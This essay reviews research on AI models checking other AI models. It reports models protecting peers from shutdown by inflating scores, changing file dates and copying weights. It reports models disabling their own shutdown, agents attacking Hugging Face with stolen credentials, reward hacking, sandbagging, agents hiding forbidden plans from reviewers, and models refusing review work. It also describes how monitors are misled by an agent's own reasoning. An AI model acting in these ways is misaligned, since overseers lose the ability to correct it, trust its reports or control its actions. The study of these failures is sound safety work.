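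Models protected even peers with poor trust scores, though less often than trusted ones. The repeated game doesn't explain this well, because the peer did nothing in return during the task and an uncooperative peer would be unlikely to do favours later. The extra protection for trusted peers looks more like gratitude, or like an imitation of how people treat colleagues who have treated them well.

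Kahn lists the explanations the researchers consider possible: role-play, patterns learned from training text, an overgeneralised idea of harm, or a real motivation to preserve other models. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from the research centre behind the study, says that "peer-preservation" describes the behaviour and makes no claim about genuine intent.

Role-play is a serious possibility. The system prompt tells the model to read its memory, which contains only its history with the agent it is about to judge. A model that has learned from fiction how such stories go might assume the exercise is about that relationship. The standard prompt also tells the model that it doesn't need permission to complete its task, which may encourage it to act independently.

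The follow-up's sample transcripts also vary in how clearly they show misconduct. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to move only files updated in 2025 or later. It changed the date on its peer's 2024 weights so they would qualify. This defeated the rule's purpose, but the model explained the change in its final report, citing the peer's high trust score. In another, the model had to clear a server and copied the weights elsewhere before deleting them. Its instructions didn't forbid a copy, and a careful engineer might have made one too. Inflated scores are better evidence of unreliable checking, because the model reports something false about the work itself.

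An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the same models and confirmed the direction of the effect, but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, so the provider may have changed the model. The 99.7% figure should therefore not be treated as a stable property of Gemini 3 Flash.

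The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, there was no significant difference between protecting a person and protecting an AI. This is probably the most informative result so far about the models' motives. It is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems and fits better with a general reluctance to harm someone familiar, or with playing the role of a sympathetic colleague.

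In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, another model judged that its written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a justification for going ahead, so ignorance of the instructions doesn't explain the behaviour. But a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and decreased it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. A goal common to all these models would probably have produced a more uniform pattern.

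Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026), found three kinds of response among four models: overriding the shutdown, refusing on ethical grounds, and complying fully. Models also resisted their own shutdown more often when a peer was present. GPT-4o did so 1% of the time without a peer and 43% with one, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 2% to 83%. Potter and colleagues similarly found that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 1% of the time without a peer and 31% with one. Role-play or learned associations explain such large changes from a little added context more easily than a fixed goal does, although a model could also have a goal that only some contexts activate.

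A developer can reduce the risk without knowing the cause. These experiments count only the inflated scores beyond those the same model gives when nobody mentions a shutdown. A checker that sees only the work, and not who produced it, their shared history or what would follow from a low score, has much less reason to be lenient. This is easy to arrange for a model that marks isolated answers, but harder for an agent with access to company files, since the models in these experiments learned about the shutdown from documents they had to read to do the job.

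## Models reviewing the conduct of other models

A monitor reads an agent's *transcript*, the full record of its session, so a developer can't easily hide from the monitor who did the work or why.

Many monitors are ordinary language models with a suitable prompt. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, splits each long transcript into pieces and repeats the first five messages in every piece to show the monitor what the task was (METR, 2025). The monitor gives a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and a reason. People then read only the transcripts that score above a threshold.

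A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless transcripts. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tested 22 models on 3,010 samples, found a systematic trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. The right threshold depends partly on how many flagged transcripts people have time to read. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of harmless transcripts during an evaluation.

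### What a flag is worth

Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain misconduct, and a monitor that flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. It flags 800 bad transcripts and 4,950 good ones, so only 14% of its flags are correct. This monitor has the same error rates as the checker in the earlier example of 1,000 claims. Most of its flags are false because good transcripts outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1.

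The company could add a second monitor with the same error rates and show people only the transcripts that both flag. The table compares this rule with the alternatives.

| Who must flag a transcript | Bad transcripts flagged (of 1,000) | Good transcripts flagged (of 99,000) | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Both of two independent monitors | 640 | 248 | 72% |
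| Both of two monitors with error correlation 0.5 | 720 | 2,599 | 22% |
| Both of two monitors with identical errors | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Either of two independent monitors | 960 | 9,653 | 9% |

Requiring an independent second monitor to confirm each flag makes flags much more reliable, but lowers the catch rate from 80% to 64%. If the two monitors make identical errors, the second changes nothing. Even if their errors have a correlation of only 0.5, most of the benefit disappears, because the second monitor repeats many of the first one's false alarms.

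Requiring two monitors to agree also makes an unflagged transcript more likely to be bad. With one monitor, 0.21% of unflagged transcripts are bad. With two independent monitors, this rises to 0.36% if both must flag a transcript and falls to 0.04% if one flag is enough. However, when one flag is enough, people have more than 10,000 transcripts to read.

Anthropic described a similar arrangement in its February 2026 risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. To monitor its staff's use of coding agents, the company had Claude Opus 4.5 flag suspicious sessions, yielding around 10,000 flags a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then discarded common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest. A researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

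The first monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. Anthropic hadn't tested the filter that came after it. If the filter discarded a fifth of the attacks the monitor caught, the two stages together would catch 73%.

### How much misconduct monitors catch

METR had been using monitors in its evaluations without a good way to measure their reliability, so it built MALT, a set of 10,919 labelled transcripts from 21 models. People reviewed 2,690 of them and judged 1,014 harmless, while the other 1,676 showed behaviour that could undermine an evaluation. The two main kinds are reward hacking (here, getting around the rules of a task) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

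At a 5% false alarm rate, METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. They also missed some obvious cases. In one, the agent slowed down the clock that measured its program's speed, but the monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the transcript 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't interfered with any timers. Monitors also tended to give either 0 or 10, which leaves a developer little room to adjust the threshold.

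A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only about 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the transcripts.

More capable monitors may not close the remaining gap, because an agent that sandbags, or pretends to be less capable, can look just like one that really is less capable. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from its monitors, they became worse at detecting sandbagging but not at detecting reward hacking, which usually shows up in the code.

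These catch rates may overstate how often a reviewing model would catch an agent that tries hard to avoid detection. METR produced nearly all its sandbagging examples by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to misbehave, then had another model remove mentions of those instructions from the reasoning. METR acknowledges that many of the examples are obvious and that agents could be much sneakier.

The mix of transcripts is also unrealistic. About 62% of the reviewed transcripts show one of the labelled behaviours. If a monitor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate reviewed a set like that, 96% of its flags would be correct, compared with 14% in the example above.

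Hall and Thompson conclude that monitors aren't good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate would come from a simple formula:

share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%, which is correct. But if the monitor's false alarm rate on this company's transcripts is really 5.5%, it will flag 6.2% of them, and a company that still assumes 5% will estimate that 1.7% are bad. When misconduct is rare, the estimate is accurate only if the company knows the false alarm rate accurately, and people have to measure that rate by reading harmless transcripts.

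### When the agent's reasoning persuades the monitor

An agent can mislead a monitor without trying to. In an assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos 5 attacked real outside systems during an exercise while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. The company later showed the transcript to a monitor that used Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

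Removing the reasoning from every transcript would cause other failures. In another of the incidents, an internal research model broke into third-party systems. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed this if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. METR's sandbagging results also suggest that monitors need the reasoning. A developer could score each transcript with and without the reasoning, and flag it if either score is high. This would roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms, as in the last row of the table.

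Anthropic also used Claude to look for similar incidents in its records. An initial scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of how reliably Claude catches such incidents. A reviewer that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1-in-16 chance of catching all four.

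### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran an unreleased research model, but about 5% ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods and findings.

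The material for review consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as roughly 10,000 novels. Three people who each read a novel a day would need about nine years to finish them.

The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using agents that often directed other agents. In the largest batch, 122 of the 1,196 transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the review was partly circular, with copies of the model reporting on the conduct of other copies.

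These analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to look at the case, and it replied that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the agent under review had "approval from the board", meaning the message board where the agents were coordinating the attack. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved.

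The second reviewer made the assessment worse because it treated the agents' approval of one another as a reason to be lenient. In the table's terms, it made the same kind of error as the first reviewer, so asking it again was unlikely to help.

Two of the three limitations METR gives for relying on these agents are undetected errors and bias. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators caught these mistakes only after some time and expect that they missed others. Bias in what the agents selected and how they summarised it may also have made the attackers look less deceptive, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

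The third limitation is that the investigation had no strong protection against analysis agents lying. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly joined in forbidden activity during the incident, and reading about it might have made the analysis agents more inclined to cover for the other copies. The investigators saw no specific evidence of lying or deliberate understatement, but they weren't confident they would have detected it, because the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to check.

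The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. They also thought that without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available. Albergotti treats the episode as a test that AI oversight failed, but the realistic alternative was three people reading a tiny fraction of the record.

Some findings depend less than others on the analysis agents' judgment. For example, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that sent each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Investigators can check this kind of finding against the logs. Whether an agent meant to deceive is a matter of interpretation, so a sympathetic reader can bias that finding more.

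The sympathy may not have come from shared origins. Most of the transcripts came from a different OpenAI model, and language models may tend to accept the account they are reading, as Opus 4.8 did with Mythos 5's reasoning. In both cases the monitor and the agent came from the same developer, so neither case is enough to tell the two explanations apart. Giving the same transcripts to another company's model would help.

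### Leniency toward a developer's own models

Hall and Thompson ask whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company, but leave the question for later work. The existing evidence is mostly indirect and gives little sign that a monitor is lenient just because the same company made both models.

METR saw no difference in how well its monitors detected sandbagging when it told them which model had produced each transcript. Nearly all the sandbagging examples came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some of the monitors were Claude models, so the test might have revealed a strong bias in favour of transcripts labelled as Claude's. Claude monitors did perform rather poorly overall, but METR suspects that its prompt didn't suit them. The comparison can't rule out that a monitor recognises its own family's transcripts without being told.

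*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared a Qwen monitor with a DeepSeek monitor on text from a Qwen model. The Qwen monitor scored slightly lower on each task (0.840 against 0.857 on one of them), so it gained nothing from reading its own family's text. However, these tasks used line-ups of written accounts and didn't require the monitor to report misconduct.

Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats by agents running the same model. This is more direct evidence against leniency, though those cheats were easy to spot.

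The clearest evidence of leniency comes from models judging their own work in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* tested ten models on code and on actions such as handling email. In one comparison, a monitor that rated code in a fresh conversation gave a working patch a higher score than a faulty one 99% of the time. When the monitor gave its rating in the same response as the patch, this fell to 89%. In another test, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files.

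Telling the model that it had written the patch usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten when the patch appeared in a fresh conversation. The bias came from the patch appearing in the model's own turns, and giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce it.

A developer can avoid this fairly easily by giving the transcript to a fresh copy of the model. But ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. When monitors rated another model's code placed in the same position in the conversation, they still ranked patches correctly 99% of the time. A developer who tested a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of other models' transcripts could therefore greatly overestimate its reliability.

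### Why developers use their own models anyway

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. In an online discussion of the system, a commenter asked whether a scheming model would decide not to report itself.

Marcus Williams, who works on the monitoring at OpenAI, agreed that collusion was a concern. But Williams thought it made sense for now to rely mainly on the company's most powerful models, and also have other monitors, including older models, read every transcript. One reason was that the main problem OpenAI saw was models focusing too much on completing the task, or on appearing to complete it.

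This is a reasonable argument, because a model that cares only about its own task has no obvious reason to protect another agent when that task is to find misconduct. The Hugging Face incident weakens it somewhat, because hundreds of agents with different tasks helped one another, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. The incident shows that agents focused on their own tasks can come to work toward a shared goal. It doesn't show that they would have been dishonest monitors, since they were mostly trying to pass a test and nobody had asked them to monitor each other.

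Anthropic's main stated reason for trusting the Claude models that helped evaluate Opus 4.6 is that people had spent dozens of hours reviewing those models' outputs. It also says that one of them, Opus 4.5, had behaved as expected in real use. Human review should reveal a monitor that is often wrong, but it is less likely to reveal one that is lenient only in rare cases, because the reviewers may never see such a case.

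Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, recommends panels of monitors from different developers. Its suggested panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 costs $0.89 per transcript, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8 alone, or $89,000 instead of $42,000 for the 100,000 transcripts in the example. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that changing the model family may do little to reduce shared mistakes. The stronger reason to pay for a mixed panel is that a loyalty specific to one developer's models would be unlikely to stop all three monitors from reporting misconduct.

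## Evaluations written and graded by models

A monitor reviews what an agent has already done. Before release, developers also want to know what a model would do in situations it hasn't faced yet, so they test it in invented ones. Models now write, act out and grade many of these tests.

The practice began with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had language models write short questions to reveal a particular tendency, such as a wish to avoid being shut down, and used another model to discard the poor ones. They produced 154 sets of questions, and the workers they hired to check them agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Using these questions, the researchers also found that larger models more often repeat a user's own opinions back to them. But the workers could check only the questions the models had written,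 so their review could not identify questions that were missing.

### From a description to a score

Anthropic has released two tools that extend this method from single questions to whole conversations. With Petri, released in October 2025, a person writes a *seed*, a short description of a situation. An *auditor* model then invents a user, writes the instructions that the model being tested (the *target*) will see, and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript. *Petri* reports results for 14 models and 111 seeds. Anthropic has used the tool in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

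*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that needs less human input. Petri searches broadly for worrying behaviour, while Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, writes its own scenarios, and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* combines the two, so a model writes both the seeds and the scales the judge uses for scoring.

A developer might use Bloom to test whether a new model conceals its mistakes from users. Bloom first has another model read the developer's description of this behavior and explain how it might show up. If that model and the new model both treat leaving a failed test out of a progress report as ordinary brevity, the explanation won't mention such omissions, and all the later stages rely on that explanation.

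Suppose a model proposes the scenarios for testing a target that conceals its mistakes in half of its progress reports and nowhere else. If progress reports make up 2% of the target's work, it conceals mistakes in 1% of all sessions. If none of the scenarios involves a progress report, evaluators will find no concealment in 1,000 test sessions, and the usual statistical formula will put the true rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Running 10,000 sessions would lower that limit to 0.03%, even further from the truth. Evaluators could not tell from the score that a scenario was missing.

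An evaluation's questions depend on which model writes them. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions, Grok 4 produced more with a Democratic slant than any other model, while GPT-5's were mostly neutral.

In the third stage, a model plays the user and supplies the tool results. It has to push the target at the right moment, and may fail to if it doesn't recognise the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues gave a target a quirk called "increasing pep" and had four models act out the same scenarios with it. With three of them, the target scored about six points higher than an ordinary model on a ten-point scale, but with the fourth, GPT-5, it scored only one point higher. A developer who had used GPT-5 alone would have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

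The auditor's acting can also reveal the test, and a target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) addresses this with rewritten seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor redo anything implausible. Together they produced a median 47% drop in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But several targets also acted on their own initiative less often. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the opportunities for misconduct had probably become so subtle that some models missed them. Missed opportunities would appear in the scores as better behaviour.

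Next, the judge reads the transcript. If it shares the target's idea of brevity, it will give a good mark to a report that hides a failure. A person can still find the failure by reading the transcript, but a missing scenario leaves no transcript to read. Finally, a "meta-judge" writes a report on the whole suite from the judge's scores and summaries, so it can't recover anything the judge left out.

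An evaluation reports a kind of misconduct only if the scenarios cover it, the acting brings it out, the judge recognises it and the summary mentions it. Suppose these stages succeed on 80%, 80%, 90% and 90% of kinds respectively. If they fail independently, one run reports 52% of all kinds, and four fresh runs together report about 95%, because later runs can catch what earlier ones missed. If the stages fail on the same kinds in every run, one run reports 80%, but further runs add nothing. Shared blind spots therefore do the most harm to developers who rely on repeated runs to make up for weak tests.

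### How closely the graders match people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two graders rank the transcripts in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with people best on the highest and lowest scores, which matters because Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. Gupta and colleagues found no systematic error in the few cases where Opus and the people disagreed sharply.

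With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which they think partly explains why the two did best. Rank correlation also does not account for severity. A judge that marked every transcript two points too low would have almost the same correlation but would miss every case that people scored 7 or 8.

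A judge's consistency does little to reveal such errors. When Gupta and colleagues had models score the same transcript five times, Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied much more. But a judge that makes the same mistake every time would also be very consistent.

In another test, the researchers gave Claude models ten quirks through hidden instructions, then checked whether Bloom could tell each altered model from the ordinary one. It succeeded for every quirk except self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. Because Claude Opus 4.1 acted out the scenarios, the result is some evidence that one Claude model can expose odd behaviour in another. However, Bloom started with a description of each quirk, which a developer can't supply without knowing what is wrong with a new model.

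Petri 2.0 uses two auditor models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, which each run all 181 seed instructions. Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, score every transcript, which gives 1,086 scores for each target. Using several judges makes it harder for one company's judge to skew the results in favour of its own models. However, the release doesn't report how often the judges agree with people, and an error that all three make would remain in the average.

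Anthropic also warns that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The scores depend on the mix of seeds, which Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". A model that misbehaves half the time when it has the opportunity will do so in 10% of sessions if a fifth of the seeds offer one, and in 20% if two-fifths do.

### Tests that inherit their author's mistakes

*Silencer* (Yuan et al., 2025) showed that models score higher on benchmark questions they generated themselves. It traced the advantage to the topics the models chose, the style of the questions, and errors in the answer key.

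Errors in an answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time writes both the questions and the key. When it takes the test, it gives the same answers, mistakes included, and scores 100%. A better model, right 90% of the time, scores at most 90%, which happens if all its mistakes are also in the key. If its mistakes all fall on questions where the key is correct, it scores 70%.

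The same thing can happen when a coding agent writes both a program and its tests. Suppose a shop's specification allows a full refund if the customer cancels within 14 days of delivery. The agent misreads this as 14 days from the order, so it writes a program that takes the number of days since the order as its input. It then writes four tests.

| Days since order | Result the test expects | Program's result | Correct result if delivery took 7 days |
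|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| 14 | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| 15 | No refund | No refund | Refund |
| 30 | No refund | No refund | No refund |

Every test passes, and the tests even cover both sides of the deadline. But the third test checks for the wrong result, so an engineer who corrected the program would see that test fail and might conclude that the correction was wrong. More tests wouldn't help, because the program doesn't take a delivery date as input, so no test can include a slow delivery.

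Passing the tests is still some evidence that a program is correct, because the tests catch other faults. Suppose that of 1,000 programs, 800 are correct, 100 contain a slip such as a wrong sign, and 100 rest on a misreading that is also built into the tests. If the tests catch 90% of the slips and none of the misreadings, 910 programs pass and 110 of those are faulty. The chance that a program is faulty falls from 20% before testing to about 12% among those that pass, and 100 of the 110 remaining faults are misreadings.

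In a 2024 study, Huang and colleagues found that language models wrote less accurate tests and caught fewer bugs when they were shown faulty code than when they were shown correct code. A developer can avoid this by giving the model only the specification. The model could still misread the specification, so having someone else write the tests is most useful where the wording is ambiguous.

### Developers who test each other's models, and their own

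In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic's tests included an early use of Petri, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

Each company found faults in the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, although it judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. These findings are more informative than two approvals would have been, because each company could investigate the faults the other had found.

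The exchange was well suited to finding problems that one company tested for and the other had overlooked. It could also reveal faults common to both companies' models if either one tested for them. For example, Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it studied, including its own, except o3. Both sets of tests would have missed misconduct that neither company had thought of, or that was too rare to appear in a few thousand sessions. The companies' incentives are harder to judge, because rivals have little reason to flatter each other, but each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models.

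In other cases, a company uses a model to help evaluate that same model. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, staff under time pressure used the model to debug the software that ran its evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence how its own capabilities are measured. The same month, OpenAI announced that its engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to diagnose that model's test results.

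A model's help with debugging is good for fixing faults that people notice, such as a test that crashes or marks a correct answer wrong, and an engineer can confirm the repair by running the test again. Faults that raise the model's score are less likely to get attention. Suppose a test suite has ten faults that lower the score and ten that raise it, and debugging finds eight of the first ten but only two of the others. The suite now has fewer faults but is more biased, because two remaining faults lower the score and eight raise it. This would happen even if the model were honest, because people mostly ask for help when a result looks too low. For a capability that would trigger stricter safety rules, the concern is instead that faults that lower the score will be missed, since a low score is then the convenient result.

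Neither announcement gives any sign that a model tampered with its tests, but a test suite that the model had helped to repair would be poor evidence of whether it had. A better safeguard is to keep an untouched copy of the tests and have someone read every change the model makes to the working copy.

It also helps to know when a developer wrote its tests. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. Those tests can't have shaped the training, so good results on them are better evidence that the model behaves well in new situations. OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

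### Alignment research with and without a score

Developers also want AI systems to do alignment research, which would mean relying on them for remedies as well as tests. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small open model. A separate program scored every attempt on three to five benchmarks, most of them public. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers held back an additional benchmark without telling them about it.

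The leading method beat the untrained model on the held-back benchmark for all ten problems. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed any. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

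The design's main strength is that it used benchmarks to determine what worked. People had inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses from each benchmark before accepting it. Claude models did much of the other checking. Copies of Opus 4.8 approved the agents' code, and another copy looked for cheating afterwards and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Since Opus 4.8 was judging the work of its own copies, 39 is best read as a minimum.

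Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. All ten winning methods lowered the score on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 points or more, but each passed because its drop was within the margin of error. If the results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. They weren't fully independent, because every method was tested on the same 200 prompts, but the pattern still suggests a real decline that the separate checks were too weak to detect.

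In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution scored 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But Sonnet 5 chose its solutions by their Petri scores, so the result shows mostly that it could improve what Petri measures and is weaker evidence about anything Petri misses.

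Much safety research has no benchmark to decide what works. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good research proposal from a poor one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then scored the proposals again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was confident and had given scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

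The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for another human researcher is 77%. When Fable 5 prefers a proposal, the odds that the researchers preferred it too are 1.5 to 1, compared with about 3.3 to 1 when another researcher prefers it. The margin of error is about ten points either way, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

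*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the people had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that Fable 5 wrote very little and couldn't search the web, so neither the people nor the model may have shown their best judgement. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it.

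Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight open-ended machine-learning problems, seeing each result before planning the next. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the best human expert, reaching the same scores with less than half the computing power. The two benchmarks test different skills in different models, but the contrast fits the results on automated researchers. A model can recover from a poor first idea if an experiment exposes it, but it gets no such correction when it only approves a proposal.

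The final step of safety research is to combine many findings into one judgement about whether a new system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could make that judgement badly wrong even if no agent sabotages anything. Agents that share weights, training and data will produce studies with correlated uncertainties, and a reader who treats the studies as independent will be too confident, "even if no individual piece of evidence is wrong". The paper accepts that human researchers have shared biases too, so the added risk from automation depends on how much more alike the agents are.

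Such research is also hard to check because there is so much of it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what the agents had done.

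## What checks from outside the loop add

When models grade one another, their scores and disagreements can't show how large an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved this for panels of judges that give numerical scores. They treat each score as the sum of the answer's true quality, an allowance for how generous the judge is on that prompt, and an error that depends on the answer. If every judge overrates an answer by two points because it sounds confident, the scores are the same as if the answer really were two points better and the judges had made no mistake. For any amount h,

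quality + error = (quality + h) + (error − h)

For example, suppose three judges score four progress reports, two in a plain style and two in a confident one.

| Report | Judges' scores | Average | True quality if the judges share no bias | True quality if all of them favour confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain) | 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| B (plain) | 5, 6, 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| C (confident) | 7, 8, 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
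| D (confident) | 8, 7, 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

In the last column, every judge marks plain reports two points too low and confident ones two points too high. The judges' scores and disagreements are the same in both cases, although D, the report they prefer, is the best in one and only the third best in the other. Someone could find out which case is the real one by checking whether the work described in A and D had been done. Gorbett and colleagues' test with opposite claims doesn't require that check, but it detects only errors that lead a model to contradict itself.

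Without outside evidence, a method has to assume something about how the judges go wrong. *CARE* (2026) models hidden factors, such as wordiness or formality, that may push all the judges' scores in the same direction. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) corrects AI-generated labels by assuming that the labellers' errors are independent after accounting for features of each item, such as its difficulty. These methods can work well when their assumptions hold, but they may treat any other shared error as the truth. *Debiased Inference* recommends collecting human labels where that is feasible and independence is doubtful.

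Using a stronger model as the answer key doesn't solve the problem either. Afrin and Shihab show that if the key rates an answer one point too low, every judge looks one point too generous, so random errors in the key look exactly like a bias shared by the panel. They can correct for this with two keys, provided the keys' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. That assumption is most believable when the keys are of different kinds, such as an exact verifier and a model from outside the panel.

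Shared error does more damage when a developer uses the scores to choose between answers. Suppose a panel of ten judges picks the best of 100 answers from a model, and each judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, the panel overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most 1.0 point on average if the judges' errors are independent, but by up to 2.3 points if their correlation is 0.5. Auditors should therefore examine the answers the panel selects, because a sample of ordinary answers could make the panel look more reliable than it is.

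### How many items people need to check

An audit can limit the share of false claims among those the models approve. Suppose two checkers have agreed that 100,000 claims are true. An auditor picks 300 of them at random, investigates each one, and finds none false. If 1% of the agreed claims were false, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the false share is below about 1%. In general, after n random checks with no failures,

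upper limit on the false share ≈ 3/n

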